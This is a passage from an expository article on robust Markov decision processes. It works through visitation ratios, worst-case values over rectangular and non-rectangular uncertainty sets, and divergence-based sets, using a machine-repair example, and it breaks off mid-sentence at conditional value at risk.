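# Robust Markov decision processes and the ratio of state visits between transition models

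## Markov decision processes and how often states are visited

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of repeated choice under uncertainty. At each step, an agent observes the state of its environment, picks an action and collects a reward. The environment then moves at random to a next state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action, which is what "Markov" refers to. Operations researchers took up the model in the late 1940s and 1950s for problems such as managing inventories. It is now the basis of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from data how to act.

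A *robust* Markov decision process (MDP) does not assume that the transition probabilities are known exactly. It replaces the single model of how the world responds to actions with a set of plausible models, and it evaluates each policy, or rule for choosing actions, by its value under the worst model in the set. Data usually come from a single model, and another model in the set may often lead the agent into states that the data barely contain. Proofs about robust methods therefore have to control how much more often the agent visits a state under one model than under another. Value and visits are both defined for an ordinary MDP, which has one known model.

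### States, actions and values

Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, build a discounted MDP from a finite set of states, a finite set of actions and three further ingredients:

- The *transition kernel* $P$ is a table of next-state probabilities. $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that the environment moves to $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$.
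- The *reward* $r(s,a)$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, is what the agent collects for taking $a$ in $s$.
- The *discount factor* $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, shrinks later rewards: a reward $t$ steps ahead counts $\gamma^t$ times its face value.

The effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, is roughly the number of steps that matter. It is 10 for $\gamma = 0.9$ and 100 for $\gamma = 0.99$. An initial distribution $\rho$ gives the probability of starting in each state.

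A *stationary policy* $\pi$ assigns to each state a probability distribution over actions, the same one at every step. Policies could in principle depend on the whole history. With one known kernel the agent loses nothing by ignoring it: Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, proves that some stationary policy without any randomness is optimal from every starting state at once. (That guarantee can fail once there is a set of kernels.)

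The *value* of a policy from state $s$ is the discounted reward that the agent can expect when it starts there and follows $\pi$:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Big].$$

The *action value* $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the same expectation with the first action fixed to $a$ and $\pi$ followed afterwards. Their difference is the *advantage*,

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s),$$

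which measures the gain from a single departure from the policy. Since $V^\pi(s)$ is the average of $Q^\pi(s,a)$ over the policy's own actions, the advantage averages to zero under $\pi$. A positive entry therefore marks an action better than the policy's current mix.

In a small example, a machine is either working (state W, reward 1 per step) or broken (state R, reward 0). It starts in W, and $\gamma = 0.9$. From W it breaks with probability $p = 0.01$ at each step, whatever the agent does. In R the agent has two actions: "fix" restores W with probability 1, and "wait" restores it with probability 0.5. Neither action has a penalty, so "fix" is better, by an amount that depends on how often the machine is in R.

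### Discounted visitation

The *discounted visitation* of a state is the share of discounted time that the policy spends there:

$$d(P,\pi)(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \,\Pr(s_t = s),$$

where the first state comes from $\rho$, the actions from $\pi$ and the moves from $P$. The weights $\gamma^t$ add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the factor in front makes the shares add up to one. There is a more concrete reading. Suppose the process halts after each step with probability $1-\gamma$. Then $d(P,\pi)(s)$ is exactly the probability that the last state before the halt is $s$.

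Conventions differ slightly. Grand-Clément leaves out the factor $1-\gamma$, so his visits add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 10 for the machine. The factor cancels in the ratio of visits under two kernels. For problems with a fixed number of steps, Chen and colleagues use no discounting and keep a separate distribution for each step $h$, which gives the probability of being in $s$ at that step.

*When Do Off-Policy and On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Align?* (2024) stresses that discounted visitation generally differs from the long-run share of time a Markov chain spends in a state. Discounting gives early steps more weight, so the starting state affects the result. For a machine that starts in working order, the discounted visitation of R is lower than the long-run share of time spent in R.

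To get a formula, fix a policy and write $P_\pi$ for the matrix of state-to-state probabilities that result when $\pi$ picks the actions. Row $s$ holds the distribution of the next state after $s$, so each row sums to one. With $\rho$ as a column vector, the distribution of the state at time $t$ is the row vector $\rho^\top P_\pi^t$. Summing these with their discounts gives a geometric series of matrices, which converges because $\gamma < 1$:

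$$d(P,\pi)^\top = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \rho^\top P_\pi^t = (1-\gamma)\,\rho^\top (I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}.$$

*A General Perspective on Objectives of Reinforcement Learning* (2023) puts $\rho$ to the right of the matrix, as a column, which is correct if the matrix's columns sum to one. If the rows sum to one instead, this layout needs a transpose, which Grand-Clément omits at one point. The error is easy to catch because the resulting "shares" generally don't add up to one.

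The same inverse matrix produces the value. A policy's value equals its immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever it lands next (this is the Bellman equation), so $V^\pi = r_\pi + \gamma P_\pi V^\pi$, where $r_\pi(s)$ is the average reward in $s$ under the policy. Solving for $V^\pi$ gives $V^\pi = (I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1} r_\pi$. Now average over the starting state:

$$\rho^\top V^\pi = \rho^\top (I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1} r_\pi = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d(P,\pi)(s)\, r_\pi(s).$$

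The value is therefore the average reward, weighted by visitation, divided by $1-\gamma$. The kernel affects the value only through the visits. *Sample-Efficient Hypergradient Estimation for Decentralized Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states this identity for any bounded function of states and actions, so advantages can be averaged the same way.

### The machine under its nominal model

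Call the kernel with $p = 0.01$ and the repair probabilities above the nominal model. For "fix", with the states in the order W, R,

$$P_\pi = \begin{pmatrix} 0.99 & 0.01 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad (I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1} = \frac{1}{0.1009}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.009 \\ 0.9 & 0.109 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The machine starts in W, so the first row times $1-\gamma = 0.1$ gives a visitation of 0.99108 for W and 0.00892 for R. The reward is 1 in W and 0 in R, so the first column gives values of 9.911 from W and 8.920 from R. The identity holds, since $0.99108/0.1 = 9.911$.

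One can skip the matrix and balance flows instead. Discounted visits to a state consist of starts in it plus discounted arrivals from elsewhere. Write $q$ for the probability that the chosen action restores the machine. For R there are no starts, so

$$d(\mathrm{R}) = \gamma\big[p\,(1-d(\mathrm{R})) + (1-q)\,d(\mathrm{R})\big], \quad\text{hence}\quad d(\mathrm{R}) = \frac{\gamma p}{1-\gamma+\gamma(p+q)}.$$

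With $q = 1$ this is $0.009/1.009$, as before. With $q = 0.5$ it is $0.009/0.559 = 0.0161$. As $\gamma$ approaches 1 the formula tends to $p/(p+q)$, the long-run share of time spent in R.

| | "fix" | "wait" |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted visitation of R | 0.00892 | 0.0161 |
| Long-run share of time in R | 0.0099 | 0.0196 |
| Value from W | 9.911 | 9.839 |
| Value from R | 8.920 | 8.050 |

For an agent that always waits, switching to "fix" once in R has an action value of $0.9 \times 9.839 = 8.855$, a sizeable advantage of 0.805. But the values of the two policies starting from W differ by only 0.072, less than one per cent, because the machine is rarely broken under the nominal model. An analyst who fully trusts the model could reasonably consider the choice in R unimportant.

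### How a kernel comes to be wrong

The most common way to estimate the kernel is by counting. Given $N$ observed moves out of a state under some action, the estimated probability of each next state is the fraction of moves that went there. This can fail for the machine. A 100-step log that begins in W contains no breakdown with probability $0.99^{100}$, about 0.37. The estimate of $p$ is then zero, so the estimated model never reaches R and gives "fix" and "wait" the same value of 10 from W. Such a log also contains no information about how either action works.

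How fast does more data help? Chen and colleagues give a bound based on Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of independent draws. For a fixed value vector $V$ with entries between 0 and $\|V\|_\infty$, chosen independently of the samples, the error in the expected next-step value at a given state and action satisfies

$$\big|(\widehat P_{s,a}-P_{s,a})V\big| \le \|V\|_\infty\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2N}}$$

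with probability above $1-\delta$. Values in the machine cannot exceed 10, so with 100 samples and $\delta = 0.05$ the bound is 1.36. This is very loose here. The values of W and R are only about 1 apart, and even an estimate of $p = 0$ produces a one-step error of about 0.01. Bernstein-type bounds use the variance of the next-step value and do much better in such cases. What survives is the rate: halving the error takes four times the data.

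Estimation can also introduce bias in two ways. Real logs are usually trajectories, whose samples depend on each other. *On the Sample Complexity of Vanilla Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that this generally biases the estimated probabilities when the successors of a state differ in their chances of returning to it. The same paper points out that the value estimate is generally biased even if the probabilities are not. This happens because the inverse matrix makes value a nonlinear function of the kernel. Under "fix" the machine's value from W is $1/(0.1+0.09p)$, which is convex in $p$, so estimates of $p$ that are right on average give values that are too high on average. With 100 independent samples the excess is below 0.001, which is negligible for this machine. For larger problems, the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) reports second-order approximations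 by Mannor and colleagues for estimating the bias and variance from the data.

All of these errors shrink as the data grow, but more simulated data cannot correct a wrong simulator. If an engineer sets $p = 0.01$ from tests on new machines and the deployed machine is old, a billion simulated steps will give a very precise estimate of the wrong number. Chen and colleagues cite this gap between simulation and reality as a main motive for robust methods, and warn that a policy learned in an ideal environment may fail catastrophically after small changes in the real one. Grand-Clément is more cautious, noting that because value depends on the entries of the kernel in a complicated way, it is unclear whether a policy that does well under an estimated kernel will do well even under kernels close to it.

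Visitation makes the dependence easier to see. Let $P$ be the true kernel and $\widehat P$ the model, with values $V$ and $\widehat V$ for the same policy. Subtracting one Bellman equation from the other and solving for the difference gives

$$\rho^\top (V-\widehat V) = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d(P,\pi)(s)\,\big[(P_\pi-\widehat P_\pi)\widehat V\big](s).$$

The bracketed term is the one-step error in state $s$, the difference between the expected value of the next state under the model and its true expected value. The total error is the sum of these one-step errors, weighted by state visitation, times $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. This factor is 9 for the machine and would be 99 at $\gamma = 0.99$. Small one-step errors can therefore add up to a large total error over a long horizon if they occur in states the agent visits.

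When the log contains no breakdown and the agent knows that "fix" always works, the model has $p = 0$ and values of 10 in W and 9 in R. The one-step error in W is then $0.01 \times (9-10) = -0.01$. Multiplying this by 9 and by the visitation of W, 0.991, gives $-0.089$, which is the gap between 9.911 and 10. In a second case, $p$ is right and the agent waits, but "wait" restores the machine with probability 0.3, where the model has 0.5. The one-step error in R is $-0.358$, about 36 times as large as the error in W, but the value falls by only 0.076 because the visitation of R under the *true* kernel is just 0.0237. Data from the nominal model would give a visitation of 0.0161.

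## Worst-case value over a set of transition models

The nominal model puts the machine's breakdown probability $p$ at 0.01. Suppose an engineer thinks that an old machine might have any $p$ up to 0.11, and is sure of the repair probabilities. A policy then has a different value for each $p$, but the lowest of these values is still well defined. The machine is broken more often as $p$ rises, so the lowest value is at $p = 0.11$. There the flow formula gives a visitation of R of $0.099/1.099 = 0.0901$ for "fix" and $0.099/0.649 = 0.1525$ for "wait", which leads to these values from W:

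| | "fix" | "wait" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal value ($p = 0.01$) | 9.911 | 9.839 | 0.07 |
| Lowest value ($p$ up to 0.11) | 9.099 | 8.475 | 0.62 |

The choice in R looked unimportant under the nominal model. In the worst case it matters almost nine times as much.

### The robust value and the max-min problem

The *uncertainty set* $U$ is the set of kernels that the analyst regards as plausible. It is usually a neighbourhood of the nominal kernel $P_0$, and its size and shape depend on how one measures distance between kernels. Write $V^\pi_P$ for the value of policy $\pi$ under kernel $P$. The *robust value* of $\pi$ is its lowest value over the set:

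$$V^\pi_U(\rho) = \min_{P \in U} \rho^\top V^\pi_P.$$

A kernel that attains this minimum is a *worst-case kernel* for $\pi$. One always exists if $U$ is compact (closed and bounded), because the value changes continuously with the kernel. There may be several, since the transition probabilities in states the policy never reaches do not affect the value.

A robust MDP asks for the policy with the highest robust value:

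$$\max_\pi \min_{P \in U} \rho^\top V^\pi_P.$$

The agent commits to a policy first, and the kernel is then the worst one in $U$ for that policy. Researchers often describe this as a game against "nature" or "the adversary". The minimum is useful even if the environment isn't hostile, because the policy's true value cannot be below its robust value if the true kernel lies in $U$. So, as Grand-Clément notes, a set that contains the true kernel with probability 95% gives a lower bound on performance that holds with probability at least 95%.

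### Rectangular sets

The difficulty of the max-min problem depends mainly on whether the rows of the kernel can vary independently. Each row is the next-state distribution for one state and one action.

- An *(s,a)-rectangular* set is a product of separate sets of rows, one for each state-action pair: $U = \prod_{s,a} U_{s,a}$. Fixing the row for "wait" leaves every plausible row for "fix" available.
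- An *s-rectangular* set is a product over states only: $U = \prod_s U_s$. Each $U_s$ contains whole blocks of rows, one row per action, so the rows of different actions in the same state can depend on each other.
- A *non-rectangular* set links the rows of different states.

Every (s,a)-rectangular set is also s-rectangular. A set of kernels is s-rectangular exactly if combining some states' rows from one kernel in the set with the remaining states' rows from another always gives a kernel in the set, for any two kernels and any choice of states.

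The machine's set passes, because only the row for W varies (there is nothing to decide in W, so it has just one row). Now let the repair probability under "wait", $q$, also be uncertain and possibly as low as 0.3. If $p$ and $q$ vary separately, the set is still rectangular, and the worst case for an agent that waits is $p = 0.11$ with $q = 0.3$, for a value of 7.889. But both faults may come from wear, and the total amount of wear may be limited. One way to express this is

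$$p = 0.01 + 0.1x, \qquad q = 0.5 - 0.2y, \qquad x, y \ge 0, \quad x + y \le 1.$$

This set contains the kernels with $x = 1, y = 0$ and $x = 0, y = 1$ but not their combination $x = y = 1$, so it is non-rectangular. The worst case for waiting is now $x = 1, y = 0$, and the robust value is 8.475 again.

Grand-Clément dates the subject to a 1973 paper by Satia and Lave. They used sets now called (s,a)-rectangular and noticed the similarity to Shapley's stochastic games, in which two players' choices together determine how the state changes. The modern (s,a)-rectangular model comes from two 2005 papers, one by Iyengar and one by Nilim and El Ghaoui. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem introduced the name "s-rectangular" in 2013 and developed much of the theory, but Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, trace the sets themselves to Epstein and Schneider in 2003.

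### The robust Bellman equation

The robust version of the Bellman equation adds a minimum over kernels. For a fixed policy, define an operator that takes a guess $v$ of the values and returns a new one:

$$(T^\pi v)(s) = \min_{P \in U} \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\Big[r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')\Big].$$

To find the best policy, we also maximise over the action probabilities in each state, so that $(Tv)(s) = \max_\pi (T^\pi v)(s)$. The *robust Bellman equation* is $v = Tv$.

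Both operators bring any two guesses closer together by a factor of $\gamma$. Suppose $v$ and $w$ differ by at most $\varepsilon$ in every state. For any fixed kernel and action probabilities, the expression inside the minimum changes by at most $\gamma\varepsilon$ when $w$ replaces $v$, since probabilities sum to one. If every number in a collection moves by at most $\gamma\varepsilon$, then so does the smallest of them, and so does the largest. Hence

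$$\|Tv - Tw\|_\infty \le \gamma \|v - w\|_\infty.$$

The equation therefore has exactly one solution, and applying $T$ repeatedly converges to it from any starting guess. This procedure is called robust value iteration. For the machine with $p$ up to 0.11, starting from zero gives W a value of 1 after one round, 1.801 after two and 2.532 after three. After 65 rounds the error is certain to be below 0.01.

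For a fixed policy $\pi$, the solution $v$ of $v = T^\pi v$ is a lower bound on the policy's value under every kernel in $U$, whether or not $U$ is rectangular. Let $P$ be any kernel in $U$. Since $T^\pi$ takes a minimum over $U$, $v \le r_\pi + \gamma P_\pi v$ in every state. Substituting this inequality into itself repeatedly gives $v \le V^\pi_P$. Rectangularity is needed only to show that $v$ is the robust value.

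Equality requires one kernel in $U$ that attains the minimum in every state. The operator finds a minimising block of rows for each state separately. If $U$ is s-rectangular, its product structure ensures that the kernel $P^*$ assembled from these blocks belongs to $U$. Then $v = r_\pi + \gamma P^*_\pi v$, which is the ordinary Bellman equation for $P^*$, so $v = V^\pi_{P^*}$. The bound is therefore exact, and $P^*$ is a worst-case kernel from every starting state.

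In the wear example this step fails. The minimum in W is at $x = 1$ and the minimum in R is at $y = 1$, but the set contains no kernel with both. The operator still combines them and converges to 7.889, below the robust value of 8.475. Li, Kuhn and Sutter (2023) describe the general case in *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets*. Value iteration solves the problem for the *s-rectangular hull* of $U$, the smallest s-rectangular set that contains $U$.

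Grand-Clément proves that if $U$ is compact, convex and s-rectangular, some stationary policy is optimal from every starting state among all policies, including those that use the whole history. Under the same conditions, maximizing over policies and minimizing over kernels gives the same value in either order. There is therefore a pair $(\pi^*, P^*)$ in which $P^*$ is a worst-case kernel for $\pi^*$, and $\pi^*$ is an ordinary optimal policy for $P^*$. For the machine with only $p$ uncertain, the pair is "fix" and $p = 0.11$.

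### Why the best policy may be random

An optimal policy never needs to randomise in an ordinary MDP, but it may need to under an s-rectangular set of transition models. Grand-Clément gives an example with a start state, a good state G with reward 1 and a bad state B with reward 0. One action leads from the start to G with probability $p$ and to B otherwise. The other leads to G with probability $1-p$. The process then returns to the start. The value of $p$ is unknown and can be anywhere between 0 and 1.

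An agent that always takes the same action has a robust value of zero, since some $p$ sends it to B every time. An agent that chooses its action by tossing a fair coin reaches G half the time for every $p$. Its value is $\tfrac12\gamma/(1-\gamma^2)$, or 2.37 at $\gamma = 0.9$. Randomising helps because the same $p$ governs both actions, so changing $p$ to make one action less likely to reach G makes the other more likely to reach it.

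This cannot happen in an (s,a)-rectangular set. The worst row for each action can be chosen independently of the others, so each action has its own worst-case value, and a random choice only averages these values. The average cannot exceed the largest of them, so some deterministic policy is optimal. Widening the set in the example until it is (s,a)-rectangular adds a model in which both actions lead to B, so every policy then has a robust value of zero.

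The optimal mixing probabilities can be irrational. Another of Grand-Clément's examples has two states, two actions and a discount factor of one half, and its optimal policy takes the first action with probability $\sqrt3 - 1$. He also shows that the number of actions the agent has to mix in a state is at most the dimension of $U_s$ plus one, so two actions are enough when $U_s$ has a single free parameter.

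The guarantee of a stationary optimal policy also depends on convexity, except for (s,a)-rectangular sets, where it holds without it. If $p$ in the example can only be 0 or 1, the first trip reveals which it is. The agent can choose its first action by a coin toss, then repeat that action if it led to G or switch if it led to B. This policy is worth 4.29 at $\gamma = 0.9$, compared with 2.37 for the best stationary policy. If $p$ can also take any value in between, the policy loses this advantage, because at $p = \tfrac12$ there is nothing to learn and all policies are worth 2.37.

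### One kernel for good, or a new one at every step

In the definition of robust value, nature picks one kernel at the start and keeps it. This suits a simulator with a wrong setting, but the condition of an ageing machine changes over time. To model this, nature could instead pick a new kernel from $U$ at each step. Does the agent do worse in that case?

Grand-Clément shows that the effect of letting nature change the kernel over time depends on the shape of the set and on how much nature observes before each pick. If nature sees the current state but not yet the action, the worst case for any stationary policy is the same as if nature had to pick one fixed kernel from the s-rectangular hull of $U$. If nature also sees the action, the same holds with the (s,a)-rectangular hull. This is because, once the agent's policy is fixed, nature solves an ordinary MDP whose actions are choices of rows,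 and ordinary MDPs always have a stationary solution. Changing the kernel over time therefore adds only the freedom to pick rows separately, which a rectangular set already allows.

For a compact (s,a)-rectangular set, fixed and changing kernels thus give the same optimal robust value, whether or not nature sees the action. For a compact, convex s-rectangular set, the two values are equal if nature chooses before seeing the action. In the coin-tossing example, if nature chooses after seeing the toss, it can send the agent to B every time, and the value drops from 2.37 to zero.

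For non-rectangular sets, the worst-case value can depend on whether the kernel is fixed or can change at each step, even if nature's choice depends only on the current state. In the wear example, a kernel that changes at every step can have $x = 1$ whenever the machine is in W and $y = 1$ whenever it is in R. Each step still satisfies $x + y \le 1$, but the value of waiting falls from 8.475 to 7.889. An analyst who wants to limit total wear has to decide whether the limit applies to the machine's whole life or to each step separately.

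### Why non-rectangular evaluation is hard

Without rectangularity, even computing the robust value of one given policy is NP-hard. This means it is at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows an algorithm that is fast on all inputs. Grand-Clément's proof, adapted from work by Goh and coauthors, starts from the problem of deciding whether a graph with $n$ nodes and one-way edges has a *Hamiltonian cycle*, a round trip along the edges that visits every node exactly once. This problem is NP-hard.

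To turn the puzzle into a robust evaluation problem, let the nodes be the states and allow a single action, so there is only one policy. The agent starts at a node $s_0$ and earns a reward of 1 whenever it is there and 0 elsewhere. $U$ contains every kernel that moves only along edges and whose rows and columns each sum to one. The column condition links the transition probabilities of different states, because if one node sends all its probability to some successor, no other node can send any there.

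Let $\tau$ be the number of steps until the process returns to $s_0$. The value is $1/(1-\mathbb{E}[\gamma^\tau])$, so it is low if returns take a long time. The column condition caps the average return time at $n$. Because $\gamma^\tau$ is a convex function of $\tau$,

$$\mathbb{E}[\gamma^\tau] \ge \gamma^{\mathbb{E}[\tau]} \ge \gamma^n, \qquad\text{so the value is at least } \frac{1}{1-\gamma^n}.$$

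Equality requires every return to take exactly $n$ steps, as it does on a Hamiltonian cycle. The converse uses Birkhoff's theorem, which states that every such kernel is a mixture of permutations, that is, of deterministic kernels that send no two nodes to the same successor. If every return takes $n$ steps, each permutation in the mixture must visit all $n$ nodes before returning to $s_0$, so it is a Hamiltonian cycle. Deciding whether the robust value equals $1/(1-\gamma^n)$ therefore also decides whether the graph has a Hamiltonian cycle.

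The set in this proof is a convex polyhedron and the agent has nothing to choose, so the difficulty comes entirely from the link between states. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) cites this hardness result, which goes back to Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem, as the reason researchers commonly assume rectangularity. Li and colleagues cite an algorithm for s-rectangular sets described by a modest number of linear and convex quadratic constraints. Its running time is polynomial in the size of the problem and in $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error. No such algorithm can exist for general polyhedra unless P = NP. The best realistic hope for them is a running time polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$, which means each extra digit of accuracy multiplies the work.

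### Are rectangular sets too pessimistic?

The standard criticism of rectangular sets is that they allow every row to take its worst case at once. Goyal and Grand-Clement argue that if the transition probabilities all depend on a few common causes, it makes little sense to let nature pick the worst realisation for each state separately.

Estimation error raises the same problem even without common causes. Suppose an analyst estimates ten rows from independent data and gives each a pessimistic limit, with a 5% chance that the true row is worse. The chance that all ten rows are worse than their limits is $0.05^{10}$, about one in ten trillion. But the product of the ten ranges includes the corner where every row is at its limit, and the robust value may well come from that corner. Li and colleagues add that with plenty of data, the smallest confidence sets around the usual maximum-likelihood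 estimate are ellipsoids that link the rows of different states, so a rectangular set with the same coverage has to be larger. They also cite evidence from Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem that policies computed from the rectangular hull may perform poorly out of sample.

One argument for rectangularity is that the alternative is usually a problem nobody can solve exactly. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) notes that limiting nature's choices makes the robust value less conservative but the associated problems harder. The pessimism is also safe, because the value over the hull is a lower bound on the value over the original set. In the wear example, an agent that waits is guaranteed 7.889, while the correct worst-case value is 8.475. However, if the gap between the two values is larger for some policies than for others, the bound can rank those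 policies wrongly. Several groups have instead applied gradient methods directly to non-rectangular sets, but these methods either approximate the solution or take a long time to run.

### How far rectangularity can be weakened

Grand-Clément presents recent theorems showing that, in general, no condition weaker than rectangularity preserves the Bellman equation. For compact convex sets, the robust Bellman equation gives the correct optimal value for every reward function, initial distribution and discount factor only if the set is s-rectangular. With at least two states and two actions, a compact convex set is s-rectangular if and only if, for every reward function and discount factor, some policy is optimal from every initial distribution at once. The set is (s,a)-rectangular if and only if that policy can always be chosen to be deterministic.

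A one-step example ($\gamma = 0$) shows why a Bellman equation can fail when states share an uncertain parameter. One parameter $p$ between 0 and 1 governs two states, A and B. In A the sensible action pays $1-p$ on average. In B a safe action pays 0 and a risky one pays $2p-1$ on average. An agent that is certain to start in B should take the safe action, since the risky one pays $-1$ if $p = 0$. Now suppose the agent starts in A or B with equal probability. If it always takes the safe action in B, the worst case is $p = 1$ and its robust value is zero. If it chooses between the two actions in B with equal probability, it gets $\tfrac12\big[(1-p) + \tfrac12(2p-1)\big] = \tfrac14$ on average for every $p$, because the effects of $p$ in the two states cancel. The best behaviour in B therefore depends on whether the agent might have started in A, but a Bellman equation determines each state's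 action without regard to the start.

However, the theorems require the good properties to hold for *every* reward function, including those that depend on the next state. Grand-Clément points out that several non-rectangular models keep favourable properties if rewards depend only on the current state and action, as they do for the machine and in much of the literature.

The factor model of Goyal and Grand-Clement is one of these. Each row is a weighted average of $r$ next-state distributions $w_1, \dots, w_r$, the factors:

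$$P(\cdot \mid s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{r} u^i_{s,a}\, w_i.$$

The weights $u^i_{s,a}$ are known and the factors are uncertain. This form alone restricts nothing, since each state-action pair can have its own factor. The useful assumption is *r-rectangularity*, which lets each factor vary separately in its own set $W^i$. Two states that share a factor then have linked rows, so the set need not be s-rectangular. Goyal and Grand-Clement nevertheless prove that value iteration finds an optimal robust policy efficiently and that this policy can be deterministic.

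It is easy to see why the Bellman argument survives. For any guess $v$, the worst next-state value from $(s,a)$ is

$$\min_{w} \sum_i u^i_{s,a}\, (w_i \cdot v) = \sum_i u^i_{s,a} \min_{w_i \in W^i} (w_i \cdot v).$$

The worst choice of $w_i$ is the one with the lowest expected next value, and it is the same for every state and action. A single kernel therefore attains all the minima at once, as the proof requires. If rewards depended on the next state, the worst choice of a factor could differ between states, and the proof would fail.

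Letting each row pick its own copy of the factors would not lower any of these minima, so with rewards of this kind, an r-rectangular set has the same robust values as its (s,a)-rectangular hull. This counts against the claim that factor sets are less pessimistic because they link states. If an r-rectangular set gives less pessimistic values than some other rectangular set, the reason must be that the other set allows different rows.

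In two numerical examples, Goyal and Grand-Clement derived a factor matrix from an estimated nominal kernel and compared the resulting robust policy with one from an s-rectangular set and with the optimal policy for the nominal kernel. The nominal policy performed significantly worse under small changes in the parameters. The factor-based policy had better nominal, worst-case and empirical returns than the s-rectangular policy. Its better worst-case return over the factor set follows by construction, because the policy maximises that return, so the nominal and empirical returns are more informative. These favour the factor set in both examples, but they compare only two particular sets, and a smaller or differently shaped s-rectangular set might have closed some of the gap.

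Linking states through a limit on total wear, by contrast, does raise the robust value, from 7.889 to 8.475. Some sets that link states in other ways are also tractable. Goyal and Grand-Clement cite *k-rectangularity*, an extension of s-rectangularity for which Mannor and colleagues gave an efficient solution in 2016.

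## How total variation, KL and other sets limit the adversary

The engineer described the plausible machines by a range for one number, the breakdown probability. A row with many possible next states needs a more general rule for how far it may differ from the nominal row. Most papers choose a measure of distance and a radius $\sigma$, and allow every row within $\sigma$ of the nominal one. The sets below are (s,a)-rectangular, so each row has its own ball. *Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (2021) notes that the radius may differ from row to row, so an engineer who is sure of the repair probabilities can set it to zero for the rows that contain them.

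Write $P_0(s')$ for the nominal row at some state and action, and $P(s')$ for another row in the ball. Each update of the robust Bellman equation needs the lowest expected value of the next state,

$$\min_{P} \sum_{s'} P(s')\,v(s').$$

Solving the problem directly requires searching over all distributions on the state space, for every row and at every update. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this takes a lot of computation when there are many states, and that an equivalent "dual" problem requires searching over only a single number.

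### Total variation

The total-variation (TV) distance is half the sum of the absolute differences,

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,P_0) = \tfrac12\sum_{s'}|P(s')-P_0(s')|,$$

which is the amount of probability one has to move to turn one row into the other. If nature can move at most $\sigma$, it does the most damage by taking probability from the next states with the highest values and putting all of it on the state with the lowest. States in between keep their nominal probabilities. The resulting expected value is

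$$\max_{\alpha}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{P_0}[\min(v,\alpha)] - \sigma\big(\alpha - \min_{s'} v(s')\big)\Big\},$$

with $\alpha$ between the lowest and highest values.

Cutting every value above $\alpha$ down to $\alpha$ can only lower the expected value under $P$. The clipped values lie between $\min v$ and $\alpha$, so moving $\sigma$ of probability lowers their average by at most $\sigma(\alpha-\min v)$. Every $\alpha$ therefore gives a lower bound on the worst-case expected value. The bound is exact when $\alpha$ is the value at which the adversary stops taking probability away, which can be found by sorting the states by value.

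### KL and chi-squared divergence

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence and the chi-squared divergence both depend on the ratio of the new probability to the nominal one:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\|P_0)=\sum_{s'}P(s')\log\frac{P(s')}{P_0(s')}, \qquad \chi^2(P\|P_0)=\sum_{s'}\frac{(P(s')-P_0(s'))^2}{P_0(s')}.$$

For KL, suppose that nature pays a price $\lambda$ per unit of divergence and minimises the expected value plus this payment. Calculus gives the solution $P(s') \propto P_0(s')\,e^{-v(s')/\lambda}$. Every possible next state keeps some probability, but its share falls exponentially as its value rises. Substituting this row back and choosing the best price gives the dual,

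$$\max_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{-\lambda\log\mathbb{E}_{P_0}\big[e^{-v/\lambda}\big]-\lambda\sigma\Big\}.$$

Increasing the radius $\sigma$ of a KL set has no further effect once $\sigma$ reaches $\log(1/p_{\min})$, where $p_{\min}$ is the smallest positive probability in the nominal kernel. A row that leads with certainty to a next state of nominal probability $p$ has KL divergence $\log(1/p)$ from the nominal row, so at this radius nature can send the agent to the worst possible successor every time. Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*, show that the robust problem then becomes a "worst-path" problem. For the row of state W, where the breakdown probability is 0.01, the threshold is 4.61.

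For chi-squared, the clipping argument works again, with the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality bounding the change in the average. The worst-case expected value is

$$\max_{\alpha}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{P_0}[\min(v,\alpha)]-\sqrt{\sigma\,\mathrm{Var}_{P_0}(\min(v,\alpha))}\Big\}.$$

As long as all the probabilities stay above zero, the adversary changes each next state's probability by a percentage proportional to how far that state's value is from the nominal mean. With a larger radius, the probabilities of the best next states fall to zero.

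In *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) treat TV, KL and chi-squared together as *f-divergences*. These have the form $\sum P_0 f(P/P_0)$ for a convex function $f$ with $f(1)=0$. Setting $f(t)$ to $\tfrac12|t-1|$, $t\log t$ or $(t-1)^2$ gives TV, KL or chi-squared respectively.

### Capped ratios and contamination

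One can also limit the ratio itself and require $P(s')\le\kappa P_0(s')$ for every next state, for some $\kappa\ge1$. Nature then fills up the worst next states to their caps, moving upwards through the values until the probabilities add up to one. The result is the average over the worst $1/\kappa$ share of nominal outcomes, which finance calls conditional value at risk:

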